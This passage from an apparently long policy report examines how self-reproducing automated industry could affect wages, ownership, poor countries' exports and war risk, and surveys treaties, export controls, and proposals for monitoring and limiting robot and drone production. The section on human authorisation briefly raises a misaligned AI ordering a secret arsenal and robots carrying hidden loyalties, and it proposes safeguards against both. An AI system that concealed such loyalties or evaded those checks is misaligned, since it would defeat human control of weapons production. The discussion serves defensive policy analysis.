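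An economy that doubled every year would grow by 46% in under seven months, so if wages lagged only until investment caught up, the lag might be short. But the later gains probably came partly from trade unions, wider voting rights and schooling, which took decades to develop.

The gains spread even more slowly between countries. The economist Lant Pritchett estimated that income per person in the richest country was about nine times that in the poorest in 1870, and about 45 times in 1990. Other research finds that poor countries, on average, began to catch up around 1990 or later. Trammell writes that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, but Pritchett's figures make this doubtful for the earlier decades of that period. South Korea and China, among others, caught up quickly by putting cheap labour to work with imported machinery.

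### Industrial robots, jobs and pay

Robots have so far had little effect on average employment or wages, but some groups of workers have lost out. The best-known study, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, compared US areas whose industries were adopting many robots with those whose industries were adopting few. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) compares that study's results with more favourable ones from Germany and Japan. The table also includes a recent Dutch study.

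| Country | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1990–2007 | Areas with more and less exposure to robots | One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.18–0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25–0.5% |
| Germany, 1994–2014 | Areas with more and less exposure to robots | Each robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up for the loss |
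| Japan | Industries facing different changes in robot prices | Cheaper robots increased both robot use and employment |
| Netherlands, 2009–2020 | Workers at firms with and without robots | Wages fell by 1% for workers whose tasks robots could do and rose by 1.5% for others |

The Dutch study, *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025), has the most detailed data. It linked firms' robot imports to the tax records of 333,000 people who had worked in industry. The initial estimates were a fall of 5.4% for directly affected workers and a rise of 3.4% for others. Both effects shrank once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between workers, because firms that bought robots already employed people who could earn more. Firms that adopted robots produced about 15% more and employed 4% more people than similar firms, but their competitors cut jobs. The researchers counted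 a firm as an adopter once it had imported robots worth about €2,500, so some adopters may have automated very little.

John Chung and Yong Suk Lee reached the opposite conclusion to Acemoglu and Restrepo. They estimated that each robot added between 13 and 16 jobs in the US from 2005 to 2016, according to *Each industrial robot installed in recent years created between 13 and 16 jobs* (2023), a commentary from ITIF, a US technology think tank. The estimate may be so large partly because growing areas buy more robots. The robot makers' federation also argues, in IFR's *The Impact of Robots* (2026), that automation creates jobs and raises wages, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

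Pooling many studies gives a more reliable estimate than relying on one. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024), in *Will robot replace workers?*, combined 644 employment estimates from 33 studies and 195 wage estimates from 19 of them. Both averages were negative but close to zero. The published version, *Robots vs. workers* (2025), reports worse effects in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled jobs. *Robots and wages* (2025) pooled 2,468 wage estimates from 55 papers and also found an average near zero, with no economically significant effect in any group of countries. It found signs that researchers studying the United States favour negative results, so American wage losses may be smaller than the best-known study suggests.

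The losses are concentrated among people who do routine work. *Automation and Jobs* (Mammadov, 2026) studied 32 European countries from 1994 to 2019 and found that industries with more robots had fewer jobs in routine-intensive activities. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) finds the greatest exposure in jobs that pay less and require less education, so future robots may affect poorer workers most. Some of these workers may also benefit, because robots take over physically punishing tasks. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites research linking robots to better health and fewer work disabilities, but also research showing that some displaced workers end up on disability benefits.

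There is less evidence on prices. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found that, in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, robots lowered the prices of industries' products and added about 0.36 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The true productivity gain may be smaller, because studies that find large effects seem more likely to be published.

All these studies concern economies in which people still do most of the work. The world has only a little over one industrial robot for every thousand workers, so nobody can safely extrapolate from their findings to an economy with more robots than people.

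### Why full automation could break the link to wages

The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of output. If labour's share falls from 60% to 50% while output per worker rises by half, the average wage still rises by 25%. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that roughly this has happened in the United States, where they attribute 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to labour's falling share. They estimate that more automation would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied, although the estimates for the eleven countries other than the United States are much less certain. The result assumes competitive markets. If labour's share fell because firms had gained monopoly power, wages would probably fall too.

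This is encouraging for wages under partial automation. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which wages fall only if AI can replace labour much more easily than existing estimates suggest. Full automation meets that condition, so wages could still fall under it.

Investment has usually raised wages because new machines needed people to run them, which made workers more valuable. Trammell points out that machines able to run themselves would end this effect. But as long as people remained essential for even a few important goods, wages might rise very steeply, so workers could do well until shortly before automation was complete.

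*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the economy afterwards, with machines and people adding to output separately and each worker earning what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. If one robot does the work of one person, people receive half of all income when there are equal numbers of each, but only about 0.1% when there are a thousand robots per person. Their share falls because the economy grows enormously while their wage stays the same.

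In Restrepo's model, average wages still end up higher than before AGI. Whether manual workers' wages do too depends on how much the machines cost. If a $30,000 robot works 8,000 hours a year, lasts eight years and has to earn its owner a 70% annual return, it must bring in about $25,000 a year, or $3 an hour. A person competing with it could not charge more for the same work. A lower required return would push the wage down further.

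### Ownership, taxes and falling prices

If people no longer received the gains through wages, they would need to own machines, receive money from those who do, or benefit from lower prices. Ownership is now very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell gives US figures of 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42% own no shares. Poorer households with some wealth hold much of it in their homes, which would not help to make robots. If all income came from capital and people owned it as they do today, the Gini coefficient for income would exceed the highest national figure on record, 0.63 in South Africa.

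Transfers could prevent this at a low tax rate. If output rose sixteenfold, a tax that took one sixteenth of it would raise as much as the entire economy produces today. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favour a basic income funded by taxes. A public investment fund could serve a similar purpose, and Autor and Kausik cite Norway's, which holds the country's oil profits. Either would depend on citizens keeping enough political influence to insist on their share.

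Collecting the tax could be difficult because investors can move their capital abroad. In Trammell's example, an investor has equal amounts in two countries and responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. The low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade if the return is 5%, but after only a year if it is 100%. Trammell therefore thinks countries would have to tax capital jointly, and accepts that the tax would slow growth.

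Owners cannot move land and minerals abroad to avoid tax, but these earn only about 5% of income, which Trammell considers too little to stop inequality from growing. Taxing that income could still raise enough to end severe poverty. If the share stayed at 5% while output rose sixteenfold, taxing it fully would raise the equivalent of four-fifths of today's output.

Falling prices would help even people who owned nothing, provided they had some income. If a household spends 40% of its budget on goods whose prices fall by 90%, its usual purchases cost 36% less. A pensioner would be much better off, but a worker whose pay had halved would still be worse off.

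### Countries that export labour-intensive goods

Poor countries that export goods made with cheap labour could lose their main route out of poverty. Garments make up more than four-fifths of Bangladesh's goods exports and employ millions of people. If robots could sew as cheaply in Ohio as people do in Dhaka, American buyers would have less reason to import clothes.

There are already signs that ordinary robots in rich countries reduce employment in poorer ones. Guarascio and colleagues cite studies that found lower employment in parts of Mexico and Colombia exposed to US automation, and a smaller share of manufacturing jobs in Brazilian industries exposed to foreign robots. Another study they cite covered 43 countries from 2000 to 2014 and linked one extra robot per thousand workers to a 3.5% increase in reshoring, where firms bring production back from abroad. Rich countries may gain few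 of the jobs that poor countries lose this way.

Trammell expects poor countries to catch up more slowly or stop catching up, because they have abundant labour and automated production would no longer require it. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Natural resources would help some countries, but their citizens would not always benefit. For example, foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

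A constant income ratio between rich and poor countries would matter less if poor countries had self-reproducing industries of their own. A country with a tenth of the capital per person would still have a tenth of the rich country's income, but if both economies doubled every year, it would reach any given living standard 3.3 years later. It would first need to acquire the machines and the AI that runs them. A rich country could provide a small starting set at little cost to itself, though it might hesitate to give a possible rival the means to make weapons.

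### Whether abundance would make war less likely

Eric Drexler argues that the prospect of abundance could itself make the transition safer. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asks what would happen if humanity had a thousand times as many resources, and concludes that cooperating would be a safer way to become better off than fighting over them. A later essay with the same title bases this conclusion on the assumption that each doubling of wealth is worth about the same to its owner.

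Suppose two rivals each hold half of all resources. They can share any growth equally, or one can try to seize 90% of the total. If the attempt fails, the aggressor keeps only what it had at the start. The last column gives the chance of success above which trying is worthwhile.

| Growth in total resources | Equal sharing multiplies each side's holdings by | Seizing 90% multiplies them by | Chance of success needed |
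|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.8 | Any |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 2 times | 2 | 3.6 | 54% |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 1,800 | 92% |

With thousandfold growth, an 8% risk of failure is enough to make sharing the better choice. The case for sharing would be stronger if a war left the aggressor poorer than before.

But the essay's argument works only if leaders in effect make a single decision about the whole thousandfold gain. If they decide each year how to divide one more doubling, a 54% chance of success is enough to tempt them. The argument is also about wealth, while many governments care more about security. The essay accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem. It asserts that defences could keep a weaker country safe, but does not show how. A government that expected its rival to use new wealth for conquest would still face the commitment problem.

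The historical evidence on whether trade prevents war is mixed. In 1910 the British writer Norman Angell argued that conquest no longer paid among industrial countries because their economies depended on one another. Four years later, Britain and Germany went to war although each was among the other's largest trading partners. Angell was largely right about the costs, but they did not prevent the war. Dale Copeland attributes the war partly to Germany's fear of Russia. He argues that trade encourages peace only while states expect it to continue. A country that depends on imports and expects to lose them has a reason to fight for secure supplies.

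Statistical studies disagree as well. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that countries that trade more with each other have fewer military disputes, while Katherine Barbieri, using different measures, found that close trading ties can increase them. The effect of trade is hard to isolate because countries also avoid trading with likely enemies. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig studied conflicts between 1950 and 2000. They found that two countries are less likely to go to war if they trade with each other, but more likely if they also trade with many other countries, because they then depend less on each other.

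That finding is a reason to worry about self-reproducing industry, which could make a country independent of all its trading partners. Prosperity might still reduce some conflicts. Erik Gartzke argues that rich neighbours have less reason to fight over territory, although wealth also makes it easier to fight far from home. In 1914, European leaders could already see that peace was making their countries richer, but those who feared decline still went to war. This does not refute Drexler, because no state has ever faced the prospect of thousandfold growth.

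## Rules and proposals for governing automated production

Governments have sometimes agreed to limit what their industries make, and a few of these agreements worked for years. They worked best when outsiders could count large, distinctive objects or recognise a plant by its equipment, but automated industry would consist mostly of ordinary-looking factories. As of late 2026, no American or Chinese rule on robots or drones is meant to limit the growth of automated industry, and several American measures are meant to expand domestic production.

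### Earlier limits on production

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. In the long run, Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship took about three years to build, in a yard that foreign naval attachés could watch. The five powers scrapped dozens of ships and ended an expensive race. But the treaty limited the size of cruisers and not their number, so the powers competed in cruisers until a further treaty in 1930. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the tonnage limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

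The treaty limited ships, not shipyards, but shipbuilding capacity shrank too. British firms closed so much armour-plate capacity that the navy had to order some from Czechoslovakia when it rearmed in the late 1930s. A limit on output can therefore reduce the capacity to produce, if that capacity depends on specialised plants and skilled workers who need regular orders. An automated factory that could switch from tractors to tanks would lose much less capacity during a gap in military orders.

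The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent because it regulates factories directly. A member state may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous agents, for purposes such as medicine and research on protection against chemical weapons. Each reaction vessel in its main facility for making them may hold no more than 100 litres. Thousands of ordinary chemical plants must also declare their activities, and inspectors visit roughly 240 a year. Owners can cover equipment to protect trade secrets if they show inspectors in some other way that the plant complies. By 2023, members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared.

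The Chemical Weapons Convention is weakest at dealing with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

Export controls on machine tools, which cut metal into precise parts, restrict the means of production. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated these controls through a committee called CoCom. In the early 1980s, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Western governments found out only after the machines were in use. Today's controls specify measurable features, such as a machine's accuracy and how many axes it can move along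 at once. Some manufacturers also fit a sensor that locks the machine if anyone moves it. Russian arms makers have still obtained foreign machine tools since 2022, through intermediaries and from China. The controls have made these machines slower and more expensive to get, which can help a lot in a short race but is much less useful in a long one.

Automated industry has few of the features that made these agreements verifiable, because its factories could switch between civilian and military work. Its speed of growth is also a problem, since an industry that doubled every year would grow eightfold in the three years it took to build a battleship.

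### Current rules on robots and drones

The United States and China announced at least six relevant measures in the second half of 2026:

| Announced | Country | Measure | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | United States | Ban on new models of foreign-made mobile robots | 28 July |
| 5 August | China | Stricter review of drone exports to the United States | 5 August |
| 13 August | United States | Duties of up to 100% on drones and their parts | 3 September, some parts in February 2027 |
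| 19 October | China | Revised licences for drones, new ones for tunnelling machines | 18 November |
| 28 October | United States | Trade talks on robots and industrial machinery | No restrictions yet |
| 30 November | China | Licences for certain legged robots, joints and software | 29 December |

The US Federal Communications Commission cited cybersecurity and dependence on foreign suppliers to justify the robot ban, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots. Here's why* (2026). The commission's definition of the banned robots is broad enough to include robot vacuum cleaners, but the ban does not affect models it had already approved, as *US Is Banning Foreign Robots* (2026) points out.

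President Trump's proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (Federal Register, 2026) sets a 100% duty on drones over 25 kilograms and a 25% duty on most smaller ones, with lower rates for several allies. A company can import drones, parts and production equipment without paying these duties while it builds an approved drone factory in the United States. The Commerce Department had advised that American capacity "needs to be expanded rapidly".

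Trump gave a similar reason for the talks on robots and industrial machinery. He found that American companies make too few of these products for national security (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says*). If the talks fail, he may impose tariffs or quotas, or subsidise new factories. Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, calculates that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it used in 2025. To do without imports, it would have to raise its own output by 63% to 83%, and several of the most precise types have no American manufacturer known to make them in volume.

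China's controls concentrate on military uses. Legged robots need a licence only if they pass certain performance thresholds, including a top speed of at least 20 km/h and stable operation in extreme heat or cold, according to Reuters' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). The software controls are broader. According to TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026), they cover simulation, data-collection and training systems for every type of legged robot, and the controlled technologies include dexterous hands and multi-robot coordination.

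The October rules require licences for drones that can fly for at least three hours beyond the operator's sight, and also cover radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, adds that China introduced controls on tunnel boring machines at the same time. Chinese firms make nearly 70% of the world's supply of these machines.

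Chinese officials say the robot controls serve national security and non-proliferation, and that they will approve applications that meet the requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). Reuters suggests that China may also want to exploit its near-monopoly in many robot supply chains. Retaliation is a plausible motive for the August measure, described in Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S.* (2026), because it came eight days after the American robot ban and applied only to exports to the United States.

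None of these measures limits how many robots a country may build for itself or how fast its industry may grow. They might bring self-reproducing industry closer, because each country now has a stronger reason to make every part at home. The analysts Sunny Cheung and Nathanael Cheng argue in The Wire China that the United States should adopt a national strategy that uses government purchases and incentives to spread robots through manufacturing, logistics and defence.

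### Talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They gave an expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an "instrument" and will decide afterwards whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them, but the convention decides by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

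Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how diplomats weakened the draft text overnight. At about 2 a.m., it still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., after Russian objections, diplomats had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the reference to prohibitions.

States that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as others did with landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and five European countries that border Russia or Belarus have since left it because they feared a Russian attack.

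The United States and China have made more limited statements about human control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that commitment. Both statements are about using weapons, so either country could honour them while building an enormous arsenal in factories without workers.

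### Monitoring robots and factories

A shared register of robots and large factories would reduce the danger that a government overestimates its rival or notices a build-up too late. Inspectors could check the register by comparing satellite images with records of parts purchases. *The PRC's Robotics Industry* (Cheung, 2025) reports that Tesla's Optimus humanoid uses 14 harmonic reducers, a type of precision gear, and about 4.5 kilograms of high-performance magnets. A country that declared one million such robots but had acquired 28 million reducers would have to account for the extra 14 million. Orders for machine tools might give the earliest warning, since Binder expects machinery output to double within months at the start of an industrial explosion.

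The register would go out of date quickly. If industry doubled every year, an annual count could be wrong by a factor of two just before the next one. Quarterly counts would reduce the largest error to about 19%. The count would also provide little information about what the robots can do.

Monitoring would cost much less than most other measures, though detailed reports might help a rival copy a factory or choose what to sabotage. A government could also cheat by building in secret. But if a hidden sector began with 1% of a country's industry and doubled annually while the rest did not grow, it would take nearly seven years to match the rest, so inspectors would have several chances to find it.

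### Limiting weapons output

A ceiling on weapons would address the military danger directly without limiting civilian growth. Checking it at the factory gate has a good precedent. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for years and examined shipments large enough to contain a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

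Small drones would be much harder to count, because they can fit in a shoebox and share their motors and cameras with civilian models. Inspectors would do better to count fuzes and military explosives, which have fewer civilian uses. Even so, an industry with Ukraine's claimed output of 10 million drones a year could double a permitted stock of one million in about five weeks. A strict ceiling might also leave defenders short of interceptors, unless inspectors could reliably tell interceptors from attack drones.

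### Human authorisation and safeguards against a seizure of power

A government could require people from several institutions to approve each batch of weapons before an automated factory makes it. This would make it harder for one leader, a hacker or a misaligned AI to order a secret arsenal. It would hardly slow production, because a plant making one drone every second, or 86,400 a day, would need fewer than nine approvals a day if each batch contained 10,000 drones.

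Domestic auditors could test whether the lock stopped the production line when approval was missing. Foreign inspectors would learn less, because the owner could remove the lock after they left. The approvers might also approve every request, especially during a war. A plant that made civilian drones would need no approval until somebody changed its software, so the rule would also have to cover conversions.

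Forethought's proposals to divide command of robot forces and use software from several developers would protect a country's own citizens more than its foreign rivals. Safety regulation could support these proposals. *Embodied AI* (2025), a review of policies on AI-controlled robots in the United States, the European Union and Britain, finds existing rules insufficient and recommends mandatory testing and certification. Testers could also look for secret loyalties and confirm that robots in use run the approved software, although a well-hidden loyalty might appear only in untested circumstances.

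Certification could favour the largest manufacturers, which are also the firms best placed to misuse a robot force. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026. If certification cost $10 million per model, a company with those sales would pay nearly $11,000 per robot, while a company that sold 10,000 would pay $1,000. Certification would fail completely if a head of government who controlled the testers tried to seize power, so courts and legislatures would need their own experts.

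### Agreeing on growth rates

Rivals could also try to prevent a sudden shift in power by agreeing to grow at similar rates. Suppose two equal countries limited industrial growth to 15% a year and one cheated by doubling its output annually. It would be about 15% ahead after three months and 74% ahead after a year. Quarterly inspections might catch the cheating in time, if inspectors could measure industrial output that precisely. They could use electricity consumption as a rough guide, but a government might stay under the limit by diverting power from households to arms factories.

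The main drawback would be delay. At 15% a year, output takes about 20 years to grow sixteenfold, compared with less than seven in Binder's example of an economy that reinvests half its output. A uniform limit would also preserve today's ranking of countries. India has far less industry per person than China or the United States and would have little reason to accept the same percentage. A higher limit for poorer countries would be fairer, but the leading powers would have to accept that some of them might eventually be overtaken.

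### Sharing output and ownership

Shared ownership could give other countries a reason to welcome the leading country's growth. In 1951, France, West Germany and four neighbours agreed to place their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, had said that this would make war between France and Germany "materially impossible". The two countries have remained at peace, though American troops and fear of the Soviet Union were also major reasons for this.

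In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage the most dangerous atomic plants everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Countries would probably find it easier to share automated industry before any of them was far ahead. Early action also worked better in most of RAND's simulations.

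Sharing output would be simpler, and recipients could easily check that the money had arrived. If American output rose sixteenfold, 1% of it would be worth nearly $5 trillion a year at today's prices, more than twenty times the official aid that rich countries gave in 2024. This could greatly reduce poverty but would do less for security, because the leading country could stop paying at any time. Foreign shareholders would face a similar risk, as Western oil companies did in the 1970s when governments took over their fields.

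### Whether restraint could last

Binder argues that no agreement to hold back automated industry would be stable. Even if the United States and China both gave it up, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the necessary robots and AI. Countries would always be tempted to break the agreement, because one that did would be vastly richer within a few years.

This is a strong argument about wealth, but a small country would take longer to become a military threat. If a country with 1% of the world's industry doubled its output every year while output elsewhere stayed constant, it would match the rest of the world in 6.6 years, or in 11 years at Binder's slower rate of one doubling every 20 months. Other governments could use that time to put pressure on the country, cut off its supplies or drop their own limits. They would have much less time if a great power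 defected, since within a year it could have twice the output of a rival that started out equal.

A small country would also struggle to get started, because a few states control parts it could not easily make. ASML's lithography monopoly is the best-known example. Cheung adds that one Japanese company has held about 80% of the world market for harmonic reducers, and that Japanese and European firms supplied about 90% of the planetary roller screws sold in China in 2022. These screws move the arms and legs of many humanoids. China's dominance in magnets gives it similar power. If the United States, its allies and China worked together, they could probably prevent almost anyone else from building a self-reproducing industry for years.

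China and the United States are currently using these parts against each other instead. Cheung wants the United States to restrict China's access to AI chips, actuators and navigation sensors, and China is tightening its own controls. Each restriction encourages the other side to develop a substitute. By early 2025, the Chinese firm Green Harmonic had about 26% of the Chinese market for harmonic reducers. Controlling key inputs therefore answers Binder well for small countries that start late, but poorly for China and the United States, which have the most money and the strongest reasons to replace what they cannot buy.

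### The costs of control

If a few countries controlled who could buy chips and machine tools, they would also control who became rich. Poor countries already depend on foreign construction equipment, and refusing them a licence for military reasons could delay a railway or a water tunnel. Within the leading countries, strict licensing could protect established manufacturers from competitors and help a few of them dominate.

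Delaying automated production could lead to preventable deaths. Nearly five million children die before the age of five each year, mostly from causes that rich countries usually prevent, and cheap clinics, clean water and electricity would save many of them. As a purely illustrative example, if automated industry would save two million lives a year and a war over it would kill 500 million people, a one-year delay would be justified by a reduction of more than 0.4 percentage points in the chance of war. A 13-year delay, roughly what the 15% growth limit would cause, would require a reduction of more than 5.2 points. Nobody knows the true numbers, and automated industry would save far fewer lives if the owners of the machines kept most of the output. But the safety benefit needed to justify a delay grows with its length, from modest for a short pause to very large for permanent restraint.

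Monitoring and human authorisation largely avoid this trade-off because they need not slow civilian growth. Countries without advanced industry would still want something in return for admitting inspectors. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections gain access to civilian nuclear technology. A similar bargain could offer chips and robots to countries that agreed to monitoring. But the nuclear powers also promised to pursue disarmament, and more than half a century later they still have their weapons, so countries offered such a bargain might reasonably ask to receive the chips and robots before accepting monitoring.
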